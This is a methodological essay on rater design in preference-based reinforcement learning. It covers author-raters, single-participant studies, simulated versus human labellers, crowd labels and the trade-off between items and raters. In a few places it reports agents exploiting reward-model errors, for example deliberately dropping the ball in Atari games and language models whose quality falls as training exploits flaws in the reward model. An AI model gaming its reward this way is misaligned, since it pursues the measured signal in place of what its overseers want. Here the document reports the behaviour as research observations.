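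An author also has a stake in the result, which can affect the experiment even if the author is honest. An author may label more attentively than someone paid by the hour, or abandon a run that starts badly and try again. In a comparison between two methods, an author who knows which clips come from the new method may label those more carefully. Researchers could easily prevent this last problem by mixing the questions from both methods into one queue and hiding their origin.

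Finally, author-raters often set their own goal. They can pick one they expect the agent to achieve, and they can decide that an odd but attractive way of achieving it counts. They also judge whether the finished behaviour is what they had in mind, whereas a contractor working from someone else's description has to guess at the unclear cases. A real user would also set their own goal, so the experiment is more realistic in this respect but less independent.

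All of this probably makes results look better when an author provides the labels than when a stranger does. The 2017 data are not enough to estimate the size of the effect, because Christiano and colleagues report no task on which an author and a contractor each trained a separate agent.

### Later experiments with one or two raters

Researchers continued to supplement simulated experiments with small human ones. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called QPA, which asks raters about the agent's recent behaviour rather than old clips that no longer resemble what it does. The main results come from simulated raters. An appendix adds two human experiments with a running robot, though working out who the human raters were takes careful reading.

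In one experiment, the authors supplied the preferences themselves. The robot they trained ran in a natural posture, while a robot trained on simulated preferences moved more aggressively and sometimes rolled over. The simulated rater scored only forward speed, so it ranked a robot that was lying down and sliding forward above one that was standing still. This is good evidence that the reward function has a flaw, and it hardly matters that the authors did the labelling, because few people would call lying down a form of running.

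The other experiment compared QPA with PEBBLE, an earlier method, using 100 human preferences. Hu and colleagues report a notable advantage for QPA. The preferences came from "two different humans", so this is not a single-participant result. They acknowledge that the two people may have given inconsistent answers, but do not say how the labelling was divided. If each person labelled for only one method, readers cannot tell whether the advantage came from the method or the labeller.

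One run of each method with human feedback would be weak evidence for either method, even if the raters were typical, because scores vary widely between runs. With 100 simulated preferences on the same task, QPA scored 653 on average with a standard deviation of 109, and PEBBLE scored 521 with a standard deviation of 162. The average difference is 131 points, but the difference between one run of each method would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{109^2+162^2}$, or 195. If scores are roughly normally distributed, QPA would score lower than PEBBLE in about a quarter of such comparisons.

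Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, repeated their human experiment many more times. Their agent first learns a family of tasks, such as running in various directions. A person then answers ten comparisons to show it which task to perform. Because each adaptation takes only ten answers, they could run 20 on each of three tasks, or 600 answers in all. They refer throughout to "the human participant", so there was apparently only one, and they don't say whether that person was an author.

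The participant saw the robot's paths drawn on a flat map, with an arrow for the assigned direction, and chose the path that fitted the arrow better. Every question therefore had a right answer, and the participant answered 6.2% of the questions wrong. The simulated rater in the main experiments was wrong 20% of the time, and the agent did better with the human. The experiment measures quite precisely how the method performs with this participant. The result probably carries over to other people who can read a map, since the task depends so little on taste. But Ren and colleagues did not run any competing method with human feedback, so their evidence that the method beats the alternatives comes entirely from simulation.

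*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that turns each evaluator's real-time ratings into comparisons and fits a separate reward model to each evaluator. A vote among these models then produces a common set of labels, which the researchers use to train a shared reward model. Until the vote, the method is in effect a small single-participant experiment for each evaluator.

### The defence of small samples

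Many psychologists would disagree that a small number of participants is a defect. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, point out that Gustav Fechner, who studied how sensation grows with the strength of a stimulus, did most of his experiments on himself, and that Hermann Ebbinghaus was the only participant in his experiments on forgetting. Both men knew exactly what they were testing and had a strong stake in the outcome, yet their laws have held up for more than a century. Vision science papers still often report two or three observers, many of them members of the laboratory, and Smith and Little see no sign in that field of the replication failures that have troubled social psychology. They admit that the famous cases are the ones that succeeded, and that many one-person studies from the same period produced nothing lasting.

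Their central argument is that each participant can be a complete experiment. On this view, a study of three people is three experiments, two of them replications, rather than an underpowered study of the population. The researcher wants to know whether the same relationship appears in every person, and an average across participants can hide this.

Smith and Little illustrate this with simulated reaction times for four people, each with 400 trials per condition. Some of the simulated people had the effect being tested and others did not. When Smith and Little tested each person separately, they detected the effect in more than 90% of the simulated datasets from people who had it. A conventional test on the group average did as well only when all four had the effect. If even one lacked it, the chance of detection fell to about 30%. Adding participants eventually restored the group test's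 power, but the test still did not reveal that only some people had the effect.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* takes the opposite side. It warns that a study with too few participants will usually miss a true effect, and will detect one only when the effect in its sample happens to be considerably larger than the true one. The two sides disagree partly because they want to estimate different things. The warning concerns the average effect in a population, whereas Smith and Little study effects within a person, which they measure with hundreds of trials. They also recommend more participants when the aim is to estimate a population value, when each person can supply only limited data, or when measuring the phenomenon changes it.

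Their defence applies only when the measurements are precise, on a meaningful scale, and numerous enough for each person. Theories should predict specific quantities, not just that one condition will outperform another. Researchers also need to limit uncontrolled variation, for example by using practised observers, and one trial should not strongly affect the next. Most importantly, replication requires more than one participant. *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, which discusses research on animal minds, likewise treats each individual as a separate experiment that researchers replicate by testing more individuals. Even by its defenders' standards, then, a study of one person is an unreplicated experiment.

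The reward-learning studies measure performance well on benchmark tasks, where the known reward gives a score, but for backflips there is only a video. The number of measurements is a bigger problem, because the 700 answers used to train each robot in the 2017 study amount to one training run, not hundreds of trials. Ren and colleagues come closest to the small-sample ideal. They ran 20 adaptations per task and measured their participant's error rate, but they had no second participant or comparison method.

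Vision scientists also have reason to expect people to resemble each other, because their experiments probe a visual system that works in much the same way in everyone. People who judge robot tasks by written rules can similarly be expected to agree, but people who judge questions of taste cannot. If three colleagues agree about a chatbot's responses, that is poor evidence of what a fourth person would think.

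### Reversal designs with one participant

Researchers with only one participant can still make a stronger comparison than the 2017 experiments did. In *Less Is More*, Normand (2016) argues for single-case designs, which study individuals intensively, as an alternative to the group comparisons that dominate psychology. In a common version, the reversal design, the researcher measures the participant under condition A, then B, then A again, then B again. If the outcome changes at every switch, a gradual trend or coincidence is unlikely to explain it.

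In one respect, a single-participant design suits reward learning better than it suits most research on people. The software can reset the agent between runs, so nothing the agent learned under method A carries over to method B. However, the rater still gets practised or tired during the experiment.

Randomizing the order of the runs solves most of this problem. Suppose one participant completes eight runs, four with each method, in a random order. There are 70 possible orders. If the method makes no difference to the results, the probability that the four best runs all used the new method is 1 in 70, or 1.4%, however much the participant improved along the way. With 700 comparisons per run, the experiment would take at most about eight hours of labelling. If the four best runs did all use the new method, that would support the claim that the new method is better for this participant on this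 task. Repeating the experiment with a second and a third person would make it the kind of study that Smith and Little defend.

### When one person is the right sample

For a system that serves only its owner, the owner is the whole population. The sensible test is to set aside some of the owner's answers from training, preferably answers from a different day, and check how well the reward model predicts them. But if a developer claims that a personalisation method works for its users in general, each owner is one participant, and the developer needs to test the method on many of them, with separate data for each.

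One person can also refute a universal claim. The 2017 backflip, for example, refutes the claim that no one can teach a simulated robot a complex new behaviour without a hand-written reward, even though the rater was an author. Likewise, if one careful person spends an hour trying to train an agent and fails, it is false that any careful person can train that agent in an hour.

A single failure can refute only a claim that allows no exceptions. Against the claim that a method works for nearly everyone, one failure by a randomly chosen person rules out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above 95%. The agent that failed at Qbert shows that human feedback doesn't always work, but not whether an agent trained with feedback from other contractors, or from the same ones with a new random seed, would have got past the first level.

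## Simulated raters and studies with several participants

About half of the studies of preference-based reward learning on robots and games use no human raters other than, in some cases, their own authors. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that 22 tested their method with people who were not authors. Nine of those 22 included non-experts, and none gave enough demographic information to show what kind of people took part. The survey excluded work on language models, purely theoretical papers and papers available only as preprints.

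The list behind these figures gives the number of participants for 18 of the 22 studies. The numbers range from 4 to 143, with a median of 19, but they aren't all comparable. The list also counts the experiment by Ren and colleagues as one with a non-author, although they don't say who the participant was. One 2023 paper appears twice, once with 40 participants and once with none. The survey therefore can't support an estimate more precise than "about half", but that is enough to show how much of the field depends on simulated raters.

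### How simulated raters work

Muslimani and Taylor's experiments show why researchers like the usual simulated rater, which picks the clip with more true reward and declares a tie if the totals are equal. Their method, SDP, first trains the reward model on random behaviour, all of it labelled with the lowest possible reward. They added SDP to four existing algorithms and tested each on nine robot tasks, with five seeds per condition. SDP significantly improved performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never significantly reduced it. One task, in which a robot arm uses a hammer, took 7,500 clip comparisons per run. Running the four algorithms on that task with and without SDP, with five seeds each, would need 300,000 comparisons. This would take a person 400 hours at 750 comparisons an hour, the rate that Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) use to estimate labelling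 time in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

All runs with a simulated rater have the same participant, however many runs there are. Researchers also usually score the finished agent with the same reward function that supplied its labels. A person who wants something slightly different from what that function rewards will therefore look like a worse teacher than the simulated rater, even if the agent does exactly what that person wanted.

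*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that makes simulated raters less perfect. Its mistakes are random: with a fixed probability, the program reverses its answer. Its short-sightedness consists of giving more weight to the end of a clip, which a person is likely to remember best. For a clip of $H$ steps with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_H$, the program compares weighted totals

$$R^{(\gamma)}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,H-t}\,r_t, \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1,$$

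where $\gamma=1$ gives back the ordinary total. Suppose clip 1 has rewards of 4, 1 and 1, and clip 2 has rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A perfect rater picks clip 1, by 6 to 5. With $\gamma=0.5$ the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the totals become 2.5 and 4, and the short-sighted rater picks clip 2. If the program also makes mistakes 10% of the time, it will pick clip 2 nine times out of ten. Other settings let the program skip a pair or call a near-tie a tie.

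These settings are useful for checking whether a method fails when the labels get worse. They still simulate only one flawed rater, unless the researcher writes a different script for each simulated annotator, as Xue and colleagues did for 100 of them. The researcher also has to choose the flaws, and experiments with people are needed to find out whether real raters share them.

### Where people and simulated raters diverge on Atari games

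Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Most experiments used a simulated rater, with three runs per condition. In the others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compared the clips, with one run per condition.

Human and simulated feedback did about equally well in most games. Human feedback did better only in Beamrider, and was clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare.

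Carelessness is an obvious possible cause. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, so Ibarz and colleagues made the simulated rater mislabel pairs at similar rates. This did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the failure in that game, but not the results in Breakout or Pong.

In those two games, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Their instructions may partly explain this preference, since the written instructions in the 2017 experiments described hitting the ball as good, and Ibarz and colleagues instructed their contractors similarly. The agent learned that dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked clips down when the character died, although the game's score doesn't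 penalize death, and the agent became passive.

If a rater reverses 10% of answers at random, the better clip still wins nine times out of ten, and with enough comparisons the reward model will rank the clips correctly. But if every rater follows a rule that favours the wrong clip, more comparisons only reinforce the wrong ranking. A *B-Pref*-style mistake rate imitates only the random mistakes. The short-sighted setting does produce a systematic error, but it differs from anything the contractors did.

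One run per condition would normally be weak evidence for these gaps, but the explanation has some independent support. Ibarz and colleagues plotted each reward model's predictions against the game's real score and saw the two diverge. The plots make an unequal comparison, though. For the simulated rater, they show the most successful of three runs, which was trained with extra labels that the software generated from the expert's recordings. For the contractors, they show the only run. The contractors also labelled clips about every six hours, or about every 12 rounds of the agent's training, while the simulated rater answered after every round. Some of the apparent difference between people and programs may therefore come from how out of date the reward model was.

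### A crowd in place of one rater

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated labels with labels from 2,033 people from 46 countries. The agent controlled a two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run. The reward model learned from 1,000 labelled pairs of clips, 100 in each of ten feedback rounds. Fifty people judged each pair, and their most common answer became the label. Muslimani and Taylor's survey lists the study with 50 participants, which is the number per pair.

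Each score below is relative to an agent trained directly on the task's reward function, so 1.0 means that the agent trained on comparisons performed equally well.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test after the first round only | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round of feedback | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
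| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The crowd did better than the simulated rater at the beginning, when the walker was flailing. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. The simulated rater never declared a tie in the first round, because two clips almost never have exactly equal total rewards, whereas the crowd often judged neither clip better. Forcing a choice between two equally useless clips probably trains the reward model on accidental differences. Counting nearly equal totals as ties could fix this flaw in the standard simulated rater.

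The larger gap appeared only after feedback had stopped, while the agents kept training with a fixed reward model. Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd could no longer guide the agent once both clips looked roughly right, so the reward model learned from the crowd was less reliable for behaviour close to the goal. Ibarz and colleagues saw a related effect in agents that trained on a fixed reward model. The agents sometimes learned to exploit the model's errors, and their game scores collapsed while the predicted reward kept rising. A study that ends when the last label arrives could miss this difference between people and simulated raters.

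How often the two kinds of label agreed was a poor guide to how well the agents did. In the first round, the crowd's label matched the simulated one for 75% of pairs on the walking task and for only 58% on the running task, yet running had the smaller gap in performance. Nor did it help to train only on the pairs where the crowd agreed most. After the first round, the walking agent scored 0.56 with the 100 most agreed-upon pairs and 0.87 with 100 random ones. (The 100 least agreed-upon pairs gave 0.49, so disagreement wasn't a mark of quality either.)

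This comparison of human and simulated feedback, with 2,033 people, settles a good deal about majority labels, but these are much more consistent than the individual labels behind them. If each of 50 people independently picks the better of two clips 60% of the time, the majority will pick it about 90% of the time. The score of an agent trained on majority labels is therefore not an estimate of how well an agent would do with labels from the average member alone. The ten runs per condition also reused one crowd's labels, drawing 100 of the roughly 200 labelled pairs each time, so their spread shows how much the choice of pairs and the seed matter, but not how much results would vary with a different crowd.

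### Language models as simulated annotators

Tasks without a known score need another kind of simulated rater. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models to choose the better of two responses to an instruction. They built 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the prompt's format and examples, and the number of questions per request. For training data, they also reversed 25% of the answers at random. A thousand comparisons cost \$6, about a fiftieth of the price of crowdworkers.

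Before the random reversals, the 13 simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth human did (66%). Neither figure is high, since guessing would give 50%.

A single GPT-4 prompt also reached 65% agreement, but it gave a misleading picture of training. When Dubois and colleagues trained language models on human comparisons, quality rose and then fell, because the models began to exploit errors in the reward model. The 13 noisy annotators reproduced this rise and fall. The single prompt didn't, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. The single prompt was too consistent, since a held-out answer differed from the majority of three others only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy annotators.

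A follow-up test suggests that this effect comes mostly from noise rather than from rater diversity. The effect was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the random reversals, but it also seemed to appear with the reversals alone. AlpacaFarm imitates how much a crowd disagrees, but not what people disagree about. Its 13 annotators were never meant to represent 13 kinds of people, and they differ in prompt format and batch size rather than in age, politics or taste.

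The main validation tested whether methods rank in the same order with simulated and human feedback. The rank correlation was 0.98 across all the systems, but several of these were existing models such as GPT-4, for which only the evaluation differed. Without them the correlation was 0.94. Of the six systems that remain in the table of results, two hadn't learned from comparisons. The other four ranked in the same order with both kinds of feedback, which is encouraging but not conclusive, since it would happen by chance one time in 24.

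The human raters in the comparison were also a narrow group. Dubois and colleagues started with 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the authors' answers more than 70% of the time. (Their limitations section gives the number as 13.) This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but it also removes careful ones whose taste differs from the authors'. The simulator therefore reproduces the judgments of a crowd selected for agreeing with the authors.

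Current language models would probably predict the majority better than those of 2023 did, but that wouldn't make them a substitute for varied raters. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, a simulated annotator that always gives the majority's answer is as accurate as possible, yet it never gives the minority's answer, however many times it is asked. To test whether a set of language models can stand in for a varied population, researchers would have to compare each simulated group's answers with those of people from the real group, especially on questions where the groups disagree.

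### Experiments in which each participant trains an agent

Simulated raters can show that a method works when the labels have known properties. Several people have to train agents separately to show how results vary between people. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) did this with the Atari game Bowling. A trainer watches the agent play and signals approval or disapproval as it goes, rather than comparing clips, and a neural network learns to predict those signals. Nine people trained an agent with the new method, and nine used TAMER, an older method with a simpler model. Each trainer first played two games, then practised giving feedback for ten minutes with an experimenter available to answer questions. The recorded session lasted 15 minutes and produced around 1,000 signals.

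Warnell and colleagues show all nine learning curves alongside each trainer's own average score. Every agent at least matched its trainer, and six of the nine did better. If the nine trainers were a random sample, this would imply that at least 72% of people can train an agent that matches them. The 95% interval for the share who can train an agent that outplays them runs from about 30% to 93%, so it remains unproven that most people can. Each trainer's average comes from only two games, which makes some of the individual comparisons less reliable too.

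The advantage over the older method, TAMER, is better supported. Agents trained with TAMER learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and it doesn't take a large sample to detect a difference between learning and not learning. The result covers one game and trainers who had some coaching.

Each person trained one recorded agent, so the differences between the nine curves combine participant effects with run noise. A bumpy curve may reflect an indecisive trainer or an unlucky seed. The experiment did reveal a delay in human feedback that a standard simulated rater could not have shown. Trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the action it was meant for. A version of the method that allowed for delays of this length did better than one that assumed quicker reactions.

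Muslimani and Taylor's human study compared SDP with PEBBLE, the algorithm SDP builds on. Of the 16 participants, seven worked on a task in which a pendulum must swing up and balance, and twelve on a similar task with a pole on a moving cart; three did both tasks. Each participant gave 40 or 48 comparisons per method, in a session of 60 to 90 minutes. On each task, SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE in final performance, in area under the learning curve (which also rewards fast learning), or in both.

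Each participant supplied comparisons for one run of each method, so the design is within-subjects, which is rather stronger than the between-subjects design Muslimani and Taylor call it. Welch's $t$-test, which they describe for their experiments, treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, so it would waste that advantage. They also accept a significant result on either of two measures, which raises the risk of a false positive on each task. In describing the procedure, they don't say that participants took the methods in random order, which matters when people are still learning to read the clips.

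The study is decent evidence that SDP's advantage doesn't depend on having an author or a program as the rater. Participants received written advice, for example to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, so most questions had a right answer. The result should apply to other tasks of that kind, but not necessarily to questions of taste.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes R4, a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". During training, the software picks one clip from each category, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the reward model when this ranking differs from the order of the human ratings. Eight people supplied ratings on two robot tasks, and the study trained five reward models for each person. R4 outperformed an earlier rating-based method despite what Kharyal and colleagues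 call substantial variability between participants.

Having five models per person helps to separate that variability from run noise, which wasn't possible with Warnell and colleagues' design. But the forty models come from only eight people, so treating them as independent would be pseudoreplication. With the invented variances used earlier ($T=225$ and $S=100$), the standard error is 6.4 points for eight people with one run each, 5.5 for eight people with five runs each, and 2.9 for forty people with one run each.

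The mathematical guarantees for R4 assume a single rater who has a fixed reward function and never makes a mistake, so the evidence that R4 works with different raters comes from those eight people.

More participants don't always mean more independent opinions. In *Residual Reward Models*, all five volunteers could see the true scores on the screen and use them to decide close calls. A volunteer who does this is choosing by the same scores as the simulated rater. If agents trained by such volunteers perform about as well as agents trained on simulated labels, this is weak evidence that people who can't see the scores would train agents about as well.

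### Does a larger crowd train a better agent?

The studies so far hold the number of people fixed. Two robot-learning projects come closer to comparing groups of different sizes, but in both, something else changed along with the group size.

HuGE, a 2023 method, uses people's comparisons to guide a robot's exploration. One group of 109 annotators supplied 2,678 labels, and another group of four supplied 1,670. The larger group was more varied but also provided 60% more labels, so if the robot trained with its labels learns better, a reader can't tell whether the people or the extra labels were responsible.

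If all annotators are interchangeable, the larger group's 2,678 labels carry 1.6 times as much information as the smaller group's 1,670. If the intraclass correlation is 0.05, the design effect makes the 2,678 labels equivalent to about 1,230 independent ones for estimating what people in general prefer. The 1,670 labels, at more than 400 per person, are then equivalent to about 77, so the ratio is 16 to 1. The contrast between the groups is therefore mainly about either the amount of data or the number of people, depending on the intraclass correlation, which nobody measured.

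The study of GEAR, a related method for training real robots, compares 29 expert annotators with one non-expert, so group size and expertise change together. If the robot trained with the experts does better, the cause could be their expertise, or it could be that 29 people compensate for one another's mistakes. If the robot trained with the non-expert does just as well, that one person may have been good at annotating.

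A clean test of group size would compare a small and a large group of raters with the same total number of labels, the same instructions and the same kind of recruits. For example, four people could supply 400 labels each and 100 people could supply 16 each, for 1,600 in total either way. The researchers would then repeat the test with several new groups of four, because any one group might be unusually good or bad. To study expertise as well, they would need experts and non-experts at both group sizes. The effect of group size would probably still depend on the task. If a written rule determines the right label, using 100 people mostly helps by giving each rater few enough labels to work patiently. If the labels are a matter of taste, it changes which preferences the reward model is trained to predict.

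### When a small study finds no demographic difference

Muslimani and Taylor describe their 16 participants much more fully than the studies they surveyed describe theirs. They also compared SDP's results by gender, age, education and computer-science background and found no significant differences. They took this as an encouraging sign that the method works across these groups, but 16 participants are too few to support that conclusion.

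On the cart task, which had twelve participants, the average area under the learning curve was 8,720 ± 3,185 for agents trained by women and 11,770 ± 1,670 for agents trained by men, with 95% confidence intervals. The women's average was 26% lower. The reported $p$-value is 0.085, which isn't significant by the usual standard. However, a rough interval for the difference (men minus women) runs from about −550 to 6,650 points, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with a gap of more than half the men's average. A method with a gap that large would not be equally usable for everyone.

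The underlying problem is low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real difference. With six people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.8 standard deviations, roughly the height difference between men and women. It would detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which could easily matter in practice, only about 12% of the time. With seven participants split into groups of three and four, the difference must be about 2.7 standard deviations to have the same 80% chance of detection. The study of CREW, a 2024 platform for experiments on human-guided agents, had 50 participants. Even that many people, split into two equal groups, are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

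The groups in Muslimani and Taylor's comparison also overlapped. On the pendulum task, the averages for participants with and without a computer-science background match, almost to the decimal point, the averages for those with a degree and those with only a high-school diploma. Presumably these were the same two groups of people, so a significant difference would have left it unclear whether education or field of study was the cause. The two $p$-values for this split are 0.258 and 0.742, which add up to exactly 1, as they would if the tests were one-sided in opposite directions. On the cart task, the $p$-value for education is 0.794, although participants with a degree averaged 11,045 and those without averaged 6,248. A one-sided test for an advantage among people without a degree would not detect that difference.

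To show that a difference is small, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall inside that limit. If the limit is half a standard deviation and the groups are truly alike, they need about 70 people per group for an 80% chance of showing this. At 60 to 90 minutes per person, two groups would take 140 to 210 hours of participants' time. For a small study, it is more useful to publish each participant's result alongside their background, as Muslimani and Taylor plan to do with an anonymised version of their data, so that later researchers can combine these results with those from other people.

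## Dividing a rating budget between raters and items

Because people's time is expensive, researchers comparing two finished systems usually start with a fixed number of ratings. They have to decide how many items to include and how many people should judge each one. A study with $N$ items and $K$ responses per item uses $N \times K$ ratings, so a budget of 1,000 ratings could cover 1,000 items with one response each or 50 items with 20 responses each.

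$K$ is the number of ratings per item, not the number of raters in the study. With 1,000 items and $K=1$, one person might judge every item, or 1,000 people might judge one each.

In the simplest case, each rating states how much better one system's output is than the other's, and the researcher averages all the ratings. Let $V$ be the variance of the true difference from item to item, and $W$ the variance of the responses to a single item. If the responses are independent, the average has a variance of

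$$\frac{V}{N}+\frac{W}{NK}.$$

This is the earlier formula for participants and training runs, with items in place of participants, so one response per item is always best for a fixed budget. With $V=1$, $W=4$ and 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.071 for one response per item, 0.095 for five and 0.155 for twenty.

Several recent papers nevertheless recommend ten, 50 or even 100 responses per item. All of them rely on the same kind of simulation.

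### Simulating a comparison between two systems

Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, studied how far to trust a statistical test that finds one system better than another at matching human judgements. Nobody knows for certain which of two real systems is better, so they built a simulator in which the answer is known in advance.

1. For each item, the simulator draws an average score and a spread, then draws $K$ human responses around that average. These are the gold responses.
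2. System A's $K$ responses come from exactly the same distribution, so A is as good as a system can be. System B's come from a slightly wrong one, in which the average for each item has moved by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
3. A metric measures how far each system is from the gold responses. Mean absolute error, for example, takes the distance between the system's average response and the average gold response on each item, and averages these distances over all items. The difference between the two systems' errors is the test result.
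4. To find out what chance alone would produce, the simulator mixes A's and B's responses to each item, draws two new systems from the mixture and calculates the difference again.
5. After many repetitions, the p-value is the proportion of mixed results that are at least as large as the unmixed ones.

Since A really is better, a good study design should give a small p-value. Wein and colleagues tried eight metrics on simulated datasets of 1,000 items with five responses each. They found that variation between responses strongly affected the p-values, and that the choice of metric mattered most when the two systems were close in quality.

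They did not vary $N$ and $K$. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) varied both and calculated how often a test would detect the difference between A and B.

### Results that favour more responses per item

Homan and colleagues fitted the simulator to seven datasets, including toxic comments, Amazon product ratings and tweets about Brexit. Most of these had only three to six ratings per item, so the results for $K=100$ describe 100 simulated people and depend on the assumption that responses to an item are roughly normally distributed.

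With $\epsilon=0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, six of the seven datasets gave the best results on all three main metrics at $K=100$ responses per item, the largest value listed. The seventh, a hate speech collection, gave its best results with five or ten responses per item. Finding a significant difference in mean absolute error took 2,000 ratings for the toxic comments (20 comments with 100 responses each) and 100,000 for the Brexit tweets.

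Homan and colleagues make an exception for a metric called Wins, which counts the items on which A is closer than B to the gold responses. They conclude that Wins works better with more items and fewer responses per item, but their tables only partly support this. When $\epsilon=0.2$, the best $K$ was often lower for Wins than for mean absolute error, though it was still at least ten for five of the seven datasets.

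*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up study, covers categorical answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Two of its metrics, accuracy and total variation, behave very differently. Accuracy checks whether the system's most common answer to each item matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the full shares of answers. If 60% of people call a conversation unsafe and a system does so 90% of the time, the system's answer counts as correct under accuracy, but its total variation from the human answers is 0.3.

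The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result for each metric and the best $K$ at that budget. DICES is the set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people judged for safety. D3code contains 4,554 items that people in 21 countries judged for offensiveness. The two Jobs rows are for different questions about the same tweets.

| Dataset (answer options) | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: best $K$ | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: best $K$ |
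|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (3) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (2) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 (5) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 (12) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that increasing $K$ is often more effective than increasing $N$. This fits their results for total variation but not for accuracy, where one or two responses per item were best on four of the five datasets. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), later recommended more items for measuring agreement with the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

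The last row also shows a limit of these recommendations. At 240 responses per item, a budget of 250 ratings covers only one tweet, which is too few to compare two systems, however many people rate it. This design probably does well in the simulation because the two artificial systems differ in much the same way on every item. Real systems may do well on most items and fail badly on a few, and finding those failures requires more items. Pandita and colleagues did not try other kinds of error, and they could not afford to collect new ratings to check their recommendations.

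### Results that favour more items

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion using real ratings of real systems. Professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of 181 documents, and a formula converted the errors into scores. The study compared 15 systems for English–German and 13 for English–Chinese, counting one human translation in each set. Three raters judged every translation, drawn from pools of seven and six people respectively.

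Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then measured how often a second study confirmed the first. If the first study finds system A significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D, the second must rank both pairs in the same order, though it need not find the differences significant. The stable ranking probability is the proportion of repeated studies that meet this standard.

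Studies with one rating for each of $n$ documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings for each of $n/2$ documents. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend one rating per item.

The data had only three ratings per translation, so large values of $K$ could not be tested. The raters were experts who did this work regularly, so ratings from non-experts might need more averaging. A stable ranking can also be wrong, because two studies that use the same few raters may repeat the same bias.

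### Metric, task and rater assignment

These two lines of research seem to disagree mainly because they use different metrics. Riley and colleagues rank systems by average rating, so the formula at the start of this section applies and one response per item should work best. Mean absolute error measures the distance between two noisy quantities rather than an average of ratings, and extra responses per item change the size of that distance.

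Suppose that the responses to every item have a standard deviation of 0.2, and that system B's average is wrong by 0.05 on every item. With one response per item, even the perfect system A has an average error of about 0.226, because each error is the difference between two random responses. B's average error is less than 0.004 larger. With 100 responses per item, A's error drops to 0.023 and B's to 0.051, so the gap is eight times as wide.

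The next table shows the expected gap divided by its standard error for a budget of 2,500 ratings. A ratio above about 2 would usually be significant.

| Items × responses (invented example) | $K$ outputs from each system | Each system's average output known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 × 1 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| 250 × 10 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 25 × 100 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

In the middle column, as in the simulators, $K$ is the number of responses from each system as well as from people. Raising $K$ from one to 100 makes the result more than five times as strong. But sampling a system again takes no rater time. If the researcher runs each system often enough to know its average output, going from one human response to 100 makes the result only 1.4 times as strong. In this example, most of the apparent benefit of asking more people comes from sampling the systems more often.

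*Forest vs Tree* provides more direct evidence that the metric matters. On DICES, with the same simulator, the best $K$ is 1 for accuracy and 80 for total variation. Large values of $K$ can even be harmful when the metric is accuracy. With 2,500 ratings modelled on the toxicity data, the better system scored higher in 86% of simulated test sets that had 2,500 items with one response each, but in only 23% of those that had ten items with 250 responses each. Many of the other 77% were probably ties, since two good systems can easily match the majority on the same number of items out of ten.

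The best number of responses per item, $K$, also depends on how many answer options the task has. In simulations where one answer was more common than the rest, the best $K$ for accuracy was 1 with two options, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. With twelve options, a single response is a poor guide to the most popular answer. Choosing the better of two chatbot responses involves two options, or three with ties, so it falls at the low end of this range.

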